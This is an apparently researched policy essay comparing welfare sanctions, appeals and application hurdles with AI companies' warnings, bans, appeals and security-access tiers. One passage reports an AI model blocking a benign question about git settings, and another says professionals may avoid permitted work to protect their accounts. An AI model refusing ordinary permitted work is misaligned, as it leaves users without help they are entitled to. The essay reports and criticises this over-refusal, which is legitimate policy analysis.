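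Two Dutch studies found that sanctions doubled the rate at which people moved from benefits into jobs. The studies had no data on warnings, so some of the effect attributed to the benefit cut may have come from an earlier threat. *Experiments on Unemployment Benefit Sanctions and Job Search Behaviour*, by Boone, Sadrieh and van Ours, separated the two in a laboratory and found that the threat had the larger effect. The participants knew the rules, but *A review of benefit sanctions*, by Griggs and Evans, reported that real claimants knew penalties existed but rarely knew what would trigger one or how to reverse it. Such claimants may be frightened by a threat without knowing what to do about it.

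### The balance of 94 studies

Pattaro and colleagues counted how often the studies in their review found a statistically significant change in each outcome.

| Outcome | Measures | Increase | No effect | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 44 | 24 | 13 | 7 |
| Leaving benefits without a job | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Job stability | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Job quality | 11 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Earnings or income | 28 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
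| Material hardship, such as going without food | 35 | 17 | 16 | 2 |
| Health problems | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

A tally like this gives small, weak studies the same weight as large, strong ones and ignores the size of the effects. The evidence that sanctions move people into work holds up among the stronger study designs, where 10 of 14 measures showed an increase. The evidence on pay is less settled. Only six measures came from randomized experiments, all in the United States, and four of those showed higher earnings. Most studies of hardship and health could not establish that sanctions were the cause, because people already in trouble are more likely to be sanctioned.

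Serena Pattaro told members of parliament in May 2023 that DWP's draft largely agreed with the review. Both found lower pay and more people leaving benefits without work, but they differ on employment. That difference fits the suspicion that the draft's method was at fault. British claimants may also respond differently, because a sanctioned person in Britain may have no other cash income, while in several European countries someone who loses unemployment insurance can fall back on social assistance.

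### Germany's constitutional limit

Germany's highest court has ruled on how much evidence a government needs before it cuts a subsistence benefit. German job centers used to cut the basic allowance by 30% for a first breach of duty and by 60% for a second within a year, and then stop the entire benefit, including money for rent. Each sanction lasted three months. The case concerned a warehouse clerk who lost 30% after telling an employer he would rather work in sales, and then 60% after failing to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job.

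The Federal Constitutional Court's *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019) explains that the state may require people to help themselves and enforce this with penalties. The court accepted a 30% benefit cut because it was plausible that the cut, and the threat of it, would make people cooperate. It rejected the 60% cut and the total loss of benefits on the evidence available, because nobody had adequately studied whether they worked. The longer a sanction had been in force, the less the government could rely on assumptions about its effects. Officials also had to be able to waive a sanction in cases of extreme hardship and end it once the person cooperated. The court still allowed a total loss of benefits for someone who refuses, without good reason, an actual job that would support them.

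Parliament used this exception when it tightened the rules in 2026. Nearly all of the changes took effect on July 1, according to a labor ministry guide (BMAS, 2026). A breach of duty now reduces the basic allowance by 30% for three months, and repeatedly missing appointments reduces it by 30% for one month, according to *Kurzinformationen zur neuen Grundsicherung*, a summary by the local authority Landkreis Darmstadt-Dieburg. A person who refuses a real job offer can lose the whole basic allowance for up to two months. The employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, can restore it after one month if the person accepts the job or the offer has lapsed.

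The law also treats someone who misses three appointments in a row as unreachable. Their entitlement ends from the following month, though for one month they keep support other than the basic allowance (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). They can reverse this status by reporting to the job center in person, which provides the way back that the court demanded. But the loss is far greater than 30% and does not depend on refusing a job. Parliament avoided the limit by classing the person as absent instead of punishing them, and the court may have to decide whether that distinction holds. IAB, the employment agency's research institute, thought the new rules might make sanctions more effective but did not rule out that they would push people into worse jobs or out of the labor market.

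### Which AI penalties can correct conduct

Benefit sanctions are meant to make people do something, such as attend an interview, whereas AI penalties are mostly meant to make people stop doing something. Some AI penalties give users a reason and an opportunity to change their behaviour, while others only keep them away from the model.

| Penalty | How the user can recover | Can it correct conduct? |
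|---|---|---|
| Warning | Stop the conduct; nothing is lost yet | Yes, if it explains what was wrong |
| Refused request | Drop or rephrase the request | Sometimes, but it also shows a determined user which wording fails |
| Fallback | Ask something else, or accept the weaker answer | Rarely; it limits the harm of one request |
| Suspension | Fix the problem or wait | Yes, if fixing the problem ends it |
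| Loss of a tier | Qualify again | Yes, if the company says how |
| Permanent ban | None, unless the company reverses it | No; it removes the user |

The Swiss evidence favors warnings, which changed behavior about as much as the first loss of money did. But the Swiss warning letters gave a reason, and about four in ten people who received one went on to lose benefits. An AI company's warning might have less effect if it is vague or rarely followed by a penalty. A researcher who reached a forbidden topic by accident would probably respond to a clear message, but someone trying to make a weapon might only learn to be more careful.

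Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy. For businesses that connect their own software to its models, it bases warnings on the amount of rule-breaking across the entire account, so a business may be warned for a customer's violations and have to find the customer responsible. Anthropic can also put a whole organization on hold because of unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing and who have no conduct to correct. A hold may still work if it makes the organization supervise its staff, but no benefit sanction in the studies above operated through an employer or a software company.

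Companies could test warnings much more easily than Switzerland could. They could randomly vary the wording or timing among users with minor violations and count how many break the rules again. The test would need to measure genuine compliance, though, because a user who learns to avoid the classifier also stops triggering warnings.

A suspension that the user can end by cooperating is closest to what the German court had in mind. Anthropic's suspension of organizations with too many users works this way. A permanent ban for repeated minor violations gives people no further reason to improve. Neither does a ban for signing up from an unsupported location, since better behavior does not change where someone lives. Banned users can still log in to export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they can retrieve.

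### Leaving, returning and moving elsewhere

People who leave a benefit after a sanction at least appear in the statistics as having left without recorded work, whereas an AI company loses track of the users it bans. They may open a new account, use someone else's, switch to another company's model, or run one of the models that work on a personal computer, with no provider monitoring them.

There seem to be no published figures on how many banned users do any of these things. The biological weapons case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved multiple accounts, which make a ban easier to get around, but one case is little evidence of how often people return. To return, a banned user who was verified needs a second document, or someone willing to lend one. A determined person whose account was unverified may need only a new email address.

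The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Welfare sanctions and conditionality in the UK* warns that attaching conditions to support can push people away from help and move problems such as street homelessness elsewhere without resolving them. Job search theory also implies that a sanction has less effect on people who have another source of income. The threat of losing one AI model should likewise matter less to people who can easily use another. It should matter most to legitimate professionals who depend on a particular model, and they may avoid permitted work to protect their accounts.

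Some bans are meant to work by denying a user the model's help, which criminologists call incapacitation. If a company believes that a user is trying to build a biological weapon, it wants to cut them off whether or not they regret the attempt. The employment studies can't show whether such a ban works, because they measure how people respond to losing money. To judge that, a company would have to find out how much help the person lost and how soon they could replace it.

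The effect of a ban depends on what other models are available. Banning someone from Fable 5 would have done little to keep them from the security capability behind the June shutdown, because other models had it too. It would have cut off help with biology that only Fable 5 could give, at least until another model caught up. After banning a suspect, the company can also no longer observe them. Where the remaining danger is small, keeping the person on a weaker model with monitoring might prevent more harm than sending them to a service that doesn't monitor its users.

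## Notice, reasons and appeals

Someone penalized by mistake has to find out why and then reach a person who can reverse the penalty. In Britain, a sanctioned claimant can appeal to an independent judge, though few do. AI companies offer shorter appeal processes, and in most of them the company that made the original decision also makes the final one.

### From a missed interview to a tribunal

A Universal Credit claimant who misses an interview usually gets a "Tell Us Why" task in their online account and has seven days to explain. The work coach can accept reasons on a set list. Otherwise the case goes to a decision maker, who works from the coach's referral and rarely speaks to the claimant. According to DWP's *Universal Credit sanctions statistics* (2025), the claimant keeps the full payment until the decision maker rules against them.

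Claimants can therefore give their reasons before they lose money, but only in a text box. Public Law Project's *Sanctionable Failures* (2025), the full study of the 119 sanctions in Birmingham and Coventry, describes people who never noticed the task, or who wrote only a line or two when a conversation would have brought out the whole story. Some could not reply for the same reason they had missed the interview, such as being in hospital or having a broken phone. When people gave a fuller account later, DWP sometimes doubted it.

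The law does not define "good reason", and DWP's guidance to its decision makers on the subject is 111 pages long. The sanction notices that the researchers read did not explain why DWP had rejected the claimant's reason, so some claimants did not know what else to say.

A claimant who disagrees with a sanction must first ask DWP to look at the decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. DWP's published rules give claimants a month to ask, but Public Law Project says this limit does not apply to sanctions. DWP has no deadline for answering. If it confirms the sanction, the claimant normally has one month to appeal to the tribunal. DWP then has 28 days either to concede, which ends the case in the claimant's favor, or to send its papers for a hearing. A claimant who wins gets the money back.

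A sanction is usually over before an appeal against it is heard. In the Birmingham and Coventry cases, the median sanction lasted 35 days, while the median reconsideration took 48 days and the median wait from lodging an appeal to the hearing was 132 days. Including the time people needed to find advice, the median gap between sanction and appeal was seven months. DWP can lend a sanctioned claimant about 60% of the lost allowance as a hardship payment, but it recovers the loan from later benefits, and some people did not apply because they feared the repayments.

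### How often the decisions change

The last national figures on challenges to sanctions come from an early version of Universal Credit called the live service, which took only single claimants and closed in 2019. Between August 2015 and January 2018, DWP changed 29% of the sanctions it reconsidered. Tribunals overturned 83% of the sanctions that reached them, according to detailed DWP tables cited in *The DWP just quietly revealed tribunals are overturning most* (Topple, 2018).

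These percentages apply to small shares of all sanctions. DWP imposed 442,198 sanctions in that period and reversed 21,736 of them on reconsideration, and tribunals overturned another 1,067. Claimants got about 5% of sanctions overturned, nearly all on reconsideration.

The 83% may also be too high. DWP left appeals out of its main report because it suspected that its records were missing some of the sanctions that tribunals had upheld. Tribunals also changed a much smaller share of appealed sanctions on the older benefits, only 25% for Jobseeker's Allowance and 32% for Employment and Support Allowance from late 2012 to January 2018. DWP warns against comparing benefits because their rules differ, but a change in who appealed probably explains part of the gap. Until late 2013, Jobseeker's Allowance claimants could go straight to a tribunal, and there were 4,500 appeals in October 2013 alone,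 compared with 290 in the whole year to January 2018. Some of that drop happened because the benefit was shrinking, but more people with weak cases probably appealed when it was easier.

DWP has never published appeal figures for the full service, which has included everyone on Universal Credit since April 2019. Webster calls this "a serious gap". The statistics regulator asked DWP in 2015 to make clear the numbers of reviews, reconsiderations and appeals, according to a letter from its director general, Humpherson (2018). DWP says its data are not yet reliable, but that its monthly count of sanctions may include up to 5% reversed on reconsideration and up to 1% overturned on appeal. Applied to the 629,249 sanctions in the year to October 2025, those shares would mean at most about 31,000 and 6,000 reversals. These figures are weak evidence of how many other sanctions were wrong.

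The Birmingham and Coventry study is the best recent substitute. DWP changed 30 (39%) of the 77 sanctions with a known reconsideration result. By September 2025, another 36 cases had gone beyond reconsideration and finished. DWP conceded 20 before a hearing, and judges decided the other 16, overturning 11 sanctions and upholding five. Claimants therefore won 86% of these cases, although judges upheld nearly a third of the sanctions they ruled on. DWP's 20 concessions are at least as informative as the rulings, because in each one it dropped a sanction it had already confirmed.

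### Who appeals, and who gives up

About 16% of live-service sanctions went to reconsideration and 0.3% to a tribunal. *Benefit Sanctions* (Selman, 2022) examined why so few were challenged, using interviews with 15 claimants and 13 advisers and a survey with 31 responses. Most respondents had not known they could ask for a reconsideration when DWP sanctioned them. Ten discovered the sanction only when their money didn't arrive. Others knew their rights but feared provoking DWP, or assumed that its staff would side with their colleagues. DWP had no deadline for reconsiderations, so some claimants were left waiting, unable to appeal, and became discouraged. The samples were small and drawn from people in touch with advice organizations, and claimants without such contacts probably know even less.

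An adviser makes a large difference. In the Birmingham and Coventry cases, 28 of the 56 reconsideration requests made with a caseworker's help succeeded (50%), against 2 of the 21 that claimants made alone (10%). Some of the difference comes from how the researchers learned of the results, since claimants who won alone had little reason to contact the law centre again, while those who lost might come back for help. But 14 sanctions that DWP had confirmed on reconsideration were later overturned with a caseworker's support, so many people had a strong case that they could not present by themselves.

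The people who reach a tribunal are therefore unusually persistent, and they often have an adviser who thinks the case is worth pursuing. DWP has already had two chances to settle the easy cases. Because tribunal cases are not a random sample of all sanctions, multiplying 83% by the total number of sanctions would not give the number that were wrong.

DWP says that overturned decisions very often result from new evidence. That may be true, and if so, the decision maker was not necessarily careless. But the claimant still lost the money without having broken the rules, and might have given the same evidence months earlier if the decision maker had phoned.

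A low appeal rate does not show that the unappealed decisions were right. Michigan reviewed fraud findings against 62,784 people who had not appealed and reversed 70% of the findings.

### What Anthropic's ban figures can show

Few AI companies publish figures like these. Anthropic (2026) reports half-yearly totals for banned accounts, appeals and reversals.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
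|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The overturn rate jumped from about 3% in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic counted 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals, to 10.6%. The company's detection may have become less accurate as it grew, reviewers may have become more willing to give people a second chance, or one faulty rule may have closed thousands of accounts that staff then restored together. Anthropic does not break down the totals by reason, so they do not show which of these happened. Some appeals and reversals must also concern bans from the previous half-year, so the percentages are approximate.

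The 42,000 reversals are close to a minimum for the number of bans that Anthropic now thinks it should not have left in place. The true number of mistakes is unknown. If the 10.6% overturn rate held for all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. That is probably a large overestimate, because many banned accounts may be automated or belong to fraudsters who open hundreds and abandon the ones they lose. If only a tenth of the accounts belonged to people who might have appealed, and those who did appeal were typical of them, about 120,000 bans would have been wrong.

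Even that estimate could be wrong in either direction. The overturn rate among appellants could be too high because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It could be too low because innocent people may not see the notice or may switch to another company's model, and a reviewer who sees the same misleading evidence as the original system may repeat its mistake. Some bans are also correct under rules unrelated to misconduct, such as bans on people in unsupported countries.

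As with flagged requests, a published review of a random sample of bans would narrow the range, provided it included bans that nobody appealed and gave the results by account type and reason. Without such a review, a company that made appeals harder might appear to be making fewer mistakes because it would reverse fewer bans.

OpenAI has not published worldwide figures comparable to these. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives numbers for government requests and for child-safety reports, of which it sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI also publishes yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. The latest covers January to December 2025, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The 2024 report covered closures of ChatGPT accounts over content that broke the law or company policy, a narrower category than Anthropic's total.

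### What a banned or rejected user can do

A user Anthropic has banned can appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling out a form, which goes to the Safeguards team. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than usual and gives no target time. It lists general reasons for bans, such as repeated policy violations, but does not promise to tell users which conduct led to theirs. Members of an organization that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review through a button on the account screen, and people who think a warning was mistaken can email the company.

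An appeal to the same company can fail when a mistake affects many people at once. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended a large number of accounts in an incident it later reported as resolved. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user was still locked out afterward. A reply suggested this might be because the user's appeal was processed before the general fix. If so, the company rejected the appeal shortly before admitting that the suspension was wrong, and the user had to ask for another individual review. A company that discovers a faulty rule should restore the affected accounts and also reopen the appeals it rejected under that rule.

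OpenAI treats applicants to its Daybreak security program differently depending on why they fail. If an approved user's plan or security settings no longer qualify, OpenAI tells them which requirement changed, and they can fix the problem and apply again. If identity verification fails, the person may get another attempt, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the result or give details about the checks. An applicant who fails because of a clerical error in a database has no way to find out.

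Anthropic's security program is more open about its requirements. It publishes the evidence needed for each tier and advises applicants to supply links that staff can check independently, because a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier than they requested get that tier while the review continues. Anthropic recommends reapplying after the seven-day wait mainly for people who have stronger evidence or whose circumstances have changed. There is no separate appeal, so if a reviewer misreads good evidence, the applicant can only send it again.

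Published criteria may help honest applicants more than an appeal would, because applicants can use them to get the application right the first time. But criteria don't help someone the company has removed for suspicious activity, because that person needs to know what looked suspicious.

### Hearings before the benefit stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York violated the constitutional right to due process by letting officials stop welfare payments after a short notice and a written exchange, with a full hearing only afterward. The hearing had to come first because a person on welfare may have nothing to live on while the dispute continues. Recipients were entitled to notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and to question hostile witnesses, and an impartial decision maker who explained the result. The court also thought written submissions unrealistic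 for most recipients, who might not write well enough to make their case. DWP's "Tell Us Why" task has the same weakness, although the ruling has no force in Britain.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court held that the government could stop a man's disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
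3. the government's interest, including the cost and work that extra safeguards would involve.

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the court reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on poverty, that medical reports were more reliable evidence than witnesses' accounts of someone's conduct, and that Eldridge would get back pay if he won. Depending on the measure, the agency's reversal rate ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed to a hearing. The judges distrusted such numbers partly because claimants could add new evidence at any point, and DWP makes the same argument about sanctions.

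The Mathews factors are useful for thinking about AI bans, even though they do not bind the companies. The private interest is small for a casual user and large for a firm whose product runs on the model. Extra procedure helps most when the decision depends on context, as when a security tester can produce a client's written permission. It helps much less when the evidence is an exact match to a known image of child abuse. Reviewing every case before a ban would also be a heavy burden. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans average about 63,000 a day, and spending ten minutes on each before closing the account would take around 2,000 full-time staff. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals at the same pace would take about 75.

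A hearing before every ban is therefore unrealistic, and for a suspected weapons project it would be reckless, since the person could continue until the hearing. For an established customer whose use looks suspicious but not dangerous, a company could ask for an explanation first and restrict only the risky requests while it waits. The court allowed something similar in Mathews, where the man could respond in writing before his payments stopped and have a full hearing later.

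The US Constitution's due process requirements bind governments and generally don't apply when a private company closes an account. They can apply when the government itself makes decisions about access. US officials help Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access, and in June 2026 they ordered the company to exclude foreign nationals. No court seems to have decided what notice or hearing people are due in such cases, and foreigners outside the United States would have the weakest claim.

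### European rules that bind companies

European law does reach private companies, mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online intermediaries, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Rule | What the user gets | Which AI services it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 17 | A specific statement of reasons, including the facts, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to object | Services that store users' content, when the restriction is about that content |
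| DSA Article 20 | A free internal complaint for at least six months, with a decision that is not purely automated | Only services that also spread users' content to the public |
| DSA Article 21 | A certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the company | The same as Article 20 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Human review and a chance to contest a fully automated decision, where it rests on a contract or consent | Any service handling personal data, if the effect on the person is legal or similarly significant |

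An AI chatbot does not fit neatly into the DSA's categories. It stores users' conversations, which looks like hosting. But most conversations stay private, so the rules for public platforms may apply only to features such as shared chats. Anthropic says that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the act. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes how the company handles moderation decisions and appeals under the act. The requirement to give reasons probably does not cover people whom a company rejects for failing an identity check or living in an unsupported country, because neither decision is about content they provided.

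Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Anthropic says it is well below that number. ChatGPT Search had about 159 million by April 2026, according to Brandstätter (2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*), and the European Commission was still assessing its status. Designation as a very large search engine would bring risk assessments and audits, but it would not by itself give users the complaint rights in Articles 20 and 21, which apply to platforms.

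The European Commission reports that social media platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems. That is nearly three times Anthropic's latest reversal rate, but most of the platform decisions probably concerned single posts, which are easier to restore than an account that the company thinks is dangerous.

The outside bodies have been less effective. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes with six social media platforms but none with AI chatbots. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it makes many default decisions in the user's favor because platforms do not send it the disputed content. It has also called on platforms to ensure that people can challenge account suspensions. Platforms may ignore the default decisions, so they are a weak remedy. An outside reviewer of AI bans would need the right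 to receive the evidence by a set deadline.

The GDPR protects people in the EU even when the company is elsewhere, and it covers a ban whether or not anyone published anything. Anthropic issues 63,000 bans a day, so software probably makes many of the decisions alone. If so, Article 22, as the court read it in the SCHUFA case, may guarantee a genuine human review to a user who depends on the account for work, though no court seems to have decided this. An innocent user who loses an account mostly has to rely on the company's own appeal form, and in most of the world has no other specific right.

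### Whether reasons help abusers

Companies have a good argument for giving users little detail about why they were sanctioned. If a notice quotes the exact sentence that triggered a classifier, a malicious user learns what to rephrase. If it explains that Anthropic connected two accounts through a shared payment card, a fraud ring learns to use different cards. Benefit offices hardly face this problem, because a claimant who learns exactly why DWP sanctioned them can only use the information to comply, for example by attending the next interview.

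The argument applies much more to the method of detection than to the alleged conduct. A company can tell a user that it closed their account because of requests on March 3 for help breaking into a hospital's network, without saying how it noticed them. A guilty user already knows what they asked for, but an innocent one learns that the problem was the penetration test they ran that day and can send the client's contract. Abusers can forge contracts, so the company would have to confirm the contract with the client. Anthropic already prefers evidence that it can check at the source.

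For some bans, even naming the conduct would reveal too much. If a company has detected one member of a group planning an attack, a detailed notice could warn the others before the police act. Naming the conduct would also reveal too much when the evidence is mainly a link between accounts, because it means naming the link. These cases justify a vague notice but not denying a review, since a reviewer who did not make the original decision could see the full evidence even if the user can't.

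European law allows for this compromise. Article 17 requires platforms to give reasons that are as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow, except for deceptive bulk advertising. After a warning, platforms can also stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit-scoring firm, the Court of Justice held that a person can demand a clear explanation of how the firm used their data to reach an automated decision. If the firm says an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. AI companies could give an outside reviewer the same role for security-sensitive bans.

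## Eligible people who never apply or drop out

An appeal can help only someone who has received a decision. A person who opens an application form, sees what it asks for and closes it has nothing to appeal. Welfare researchers have found ways to estimate how many such people there are and whether they needed the benefit.

### What it costs to claim

The policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide administrative burden into three costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a program exists, whether you qualify and how to apply. Compliance costs come from filling in forms, collecting documents, traveling, waiting and paying fees. Psychological costs are the stress of dealing with the office and the shame of being treated as a suspect.

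All three apply to security professionals who want fewer restrictions on an AI model. They have to work out which tier covers their work and which account to apply from, because Anthropic treats a person's Claude account and developer account as separate organizations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. Applicants can't edit or cancel a submitted application, and anyone approved for the wrong organization has to apply again. They also have to provide ID, a description of their work and, for the higher tiers, professional credentials.

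The psychological cost can start with the message that blocks a request. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude about new settings in git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code. Helton received a message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, with a link to a verification form. Helton applied, but a more cautious person might have decided not to draw more attention to the account.

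### The argument for making people work for it

Some economists think a certain amount of hassle is useful. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made the classic argument in 1982. A government often can't tell who needs help, but it can make everyone stand in line. People who could be earning good money lose more from a day in line than people with few job prospects do, so they give up sooner. Those who stay still lose the day, but the government saves money by not paying people who didn't need it, and if it saves enough, the poor end up better off.

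The argument depends on who finds the hurdle burdensome. A queue takes time, which is worth more to high earners. A complicated form takes concentration and reading skill, and may be hardest for people with little schooling. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that in that case the same economic model predicts the opposite result, with the neediest people leaving first.

Deshpande and Li cite two field experiments that support the argument for hurdles. In Indonesia, researchers made households apply in person for a welfare program that had previously enrolled people automatically. The requirement mostly screened out people with higher incomes. In the United States, researchers offered application help to households that probably qualified for food aid from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) but weren't enrolled. With that help, the average recipient was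 healthier and received a smaller benefit, which suggests that the paperwork had kept out people with less need.

### Closing the office that helps with the forms

Deshpande and Li found the reverse in their study of US disability benefits. The Social Security Administration's field offices help people apply but don't make the medical decisions, so closing one makes applying harder without changing the eligibility rules. Using 118 closings, Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. They present evidence that the timing of the closings was effectively random.

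Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. To judge targeting, Deshpande and Li ask whether those who still apply are more likely to qualify than applicants were before:

new approval rate ÷ old approval rate = (1 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.93

A result above 1 would mean that the hurdle had mostly deterred people who didn't qualify, but the approval rate fell by about 7%. On average, a zip code lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards per quarter. If every lost award belonged to someone who didn't apply, nearly four in five of the people who didn't apply would have qualified, compared with roughly half of all applicants before the closing. That is an upper estimate, since some people may have applied without help and been rejected because their files were weaker.

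The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute summarizes which applicants disappeared.

| Group | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Low-severity condition | 4.8% |
| Medium-severity condition | 34% |
| High-severity condition | 17% |
| Very high-severity condition | 3.3% |
| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| High school graduates | 7% |
| College graduates | 5% |
| Earned up to $5,000 a year before applying | 11% |
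| Earned more than $25,000 a year before applying | 4% |

College graduates and higher earners were the most likely to stay, although they would have left first if hassle worked as Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed. People with very severe conditions also kept applying, perhaps because they could do little else with their time. The largest losses were among people who were quite ill but might still have managed some work.

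The added hassle was small. Waits at neighboring offices rose by about five minutes, processing took 3.4 days longer, and the drive to the nearest office was ten minutes longer. Yet people behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour, far more than most of them could have earned. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the lost applications to crowding at the remaining offices, only 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other costs of switching offices.

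They also estimated that the social costs of the closings were 5.4 times the benefits. That estimate assumes that everyone who meets the government's current standard deserves the money. If only the most severely disabled do, the benefits exceed the costs, because most of the people the closings deterred had less severe conditions. People can disagree in the same way about who should have access to an AI tier. A company that thinks only full-time penetration testers need it will be less troubled when part-time bug hunters give up.

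### When people have to report that they work

A work requirement can reduce enrollment by removing people who don't meet the condition, as its designers intend, and by removing people who meet it but fail to prove that they do. *The role of nonfinancial factors*, an article about how the Congressional Budget Office projects insurance coverage, separates these two effects. Much of the argument over work requirements is about how large the second one is.

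Colin Gray and co-authors studied SNAP's rule for adults without dependents in a 2023 paper. These adults can lose their food benefits after three months unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week. Virginia reinstated the rule in 2013 after suspending it during the economic downturn, and at that time it stopped applying at age 50. People aged 49 and 50 are otherwise much alike, so the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which treats a sudden difference between them as the effect of the rule. The rule cut participation among the people it covered by 53%, and homeless people were especially likely to drop out. The researchers found no increase in employment.

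That is strong evidence about people near 50, but younger adults might respond differently. It also doesn't show how many of those who left had been working enough to qualify.

Arkansas provides better evidence on that question. In June 2018 the state began requiring non-exempt people aged 30 to 49 on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to work or do something equivalent for 80 hours a month. They had to report their hours online every month, and those who didn't comply for three months in a year lost their coverage. About 18,000 people had lost it by the end of 2018. A federal judge stopped the policy after ten months.

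Coverage through Medicaid and the subsidized insurance marketplace fell by more than 10 percentage points compared with other states and age groups. In a telephone survey by the health economist Benjamin Sommers and colleagues, more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. About a third had not heard of the requirement. Others had trouble with the reporting system, had no internet connection or wrongly believed they didn't qualify.

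*How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?* reports no significant change in employment over 18 months. If nearly everyone in the target group was already working or exempt, a work requirement could move very few people into work. Survey respondents reported their own work, and some may have exaggerated, but only a great deal of exaggeration would change the conclusion.

### US Medicaid work requirements in late 2026

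A law that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires 44 states, counting Washington, DC, to impose Medicaid work requirements from January 1, 2027, according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*. The rules mainly cover the nearly 20 million adults who joined Medicaid when states expanded it to more people with low incomes.

The American Hospital Association's *CMS issues interim final rule* (2026) summarizes the federal rule of June 1. People must spend 80 hours a month on work, education, community service or a work program, or earn the equivalent, $580 a month. The rule exempts some people, including those who are pregnant, disabled or caring for others.

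Supporters argue that Medicaid work requirements will save the federal government about $300 billion over a decade and help people out of poverty. In Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), the Nebraska official Gonshorowski calls them a chance to "reach out a hand to our membership". The Congressional Budget Office expects 5.3 million more people to be uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

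On November 13, the administration let states postpone the Medicaid penalties. States have until December 11 to decide whether to start cutting off coverage in January or wait until July (Galewitz, 2026, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). About a dozen have said they will wait, while Iowa planned to start on December 1 (Mulvihill, 2026, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*). Democrats take control of Congress in January and want to reverse the changes.

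Nebraska started its work requirement early, applying it to new applicants in May and existing members in July. More than nine in ten people whose coverage came up for renewal in July and August qualified. Of the 533 who lost coverage, the state found that 43 had not met the requirement. The other 490 had not sent the information it asked for. Nobody knows how many of those 490 were eligible, as with the people who didn't answer California's identity requests.

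Renewals went smoothly mainly when members didn't have to do anything. Nebraska itself checked wage records and other databases for most of them. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), 97% of the 2,449 people renewed for meeting the work requirement qualified through their income, which a state can often look up. Another large group kept coverage through exemptions, mostly for parents and medically frail people.

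Applicants fared worse. At least 1,090 people across both groups had lost coverage or been turned away by late September, and among new applicants 84% of the clearly reported denials were for missing paperwork. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enroll for "any other reason", a category the state had not explained. The economist Morgan Henderson found new enrollments were about 25% lower than expected, even though applications had not dropped nearly as much. Nebraska had hired no extra staff, and Henderson suspects processing has slowed because staff have more to check. That would resemble the crowding Deshpande and Li found, though in Nebraska people were applying and then getting stuck in processing.

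Montana started in July and has published little. Arkansas is trying again with a trial run in which nobody loses coverage, and it has already told nearly 64,000 people that they don't comply, according to the consumer guide *Medicaid work requirement*. If Arkansas later finds out how many of them were working or exempt, it will have a direct estimate of wrongful exclusions before anyone loses coverage.

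The recent fall in SNAP participation may be an early warning. The 2025 law extended SNAP's work rule to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 to 17. Participation fell 14%, from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their own difficulty implementing the new requirements. These totals don't separate the work rule's effect from the effects of other changes.

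### Whom a hurdle deters from an AI tier

An AI company wants to deter malicious applicants and keep legitimate ones, rather than find the neediest, so the economists' question becomes which hurdles burden attackers more than defenders.

An identity check is fairly good at deterring attackers without putting off eligible people. It takes an honest professional a few minutes, if the software works, and it removes an attacker's anonymity. A long wait works badly, because a patient attacker can wait two weeks as easily as a security firm can, and a firm responding to a break-in can't wait at all. Requiring evidence of past work falls in between. The evidence is hard to fake if staff check it at the source, but the requirement also excludes newcomers and people whose clients insist on secrecy.

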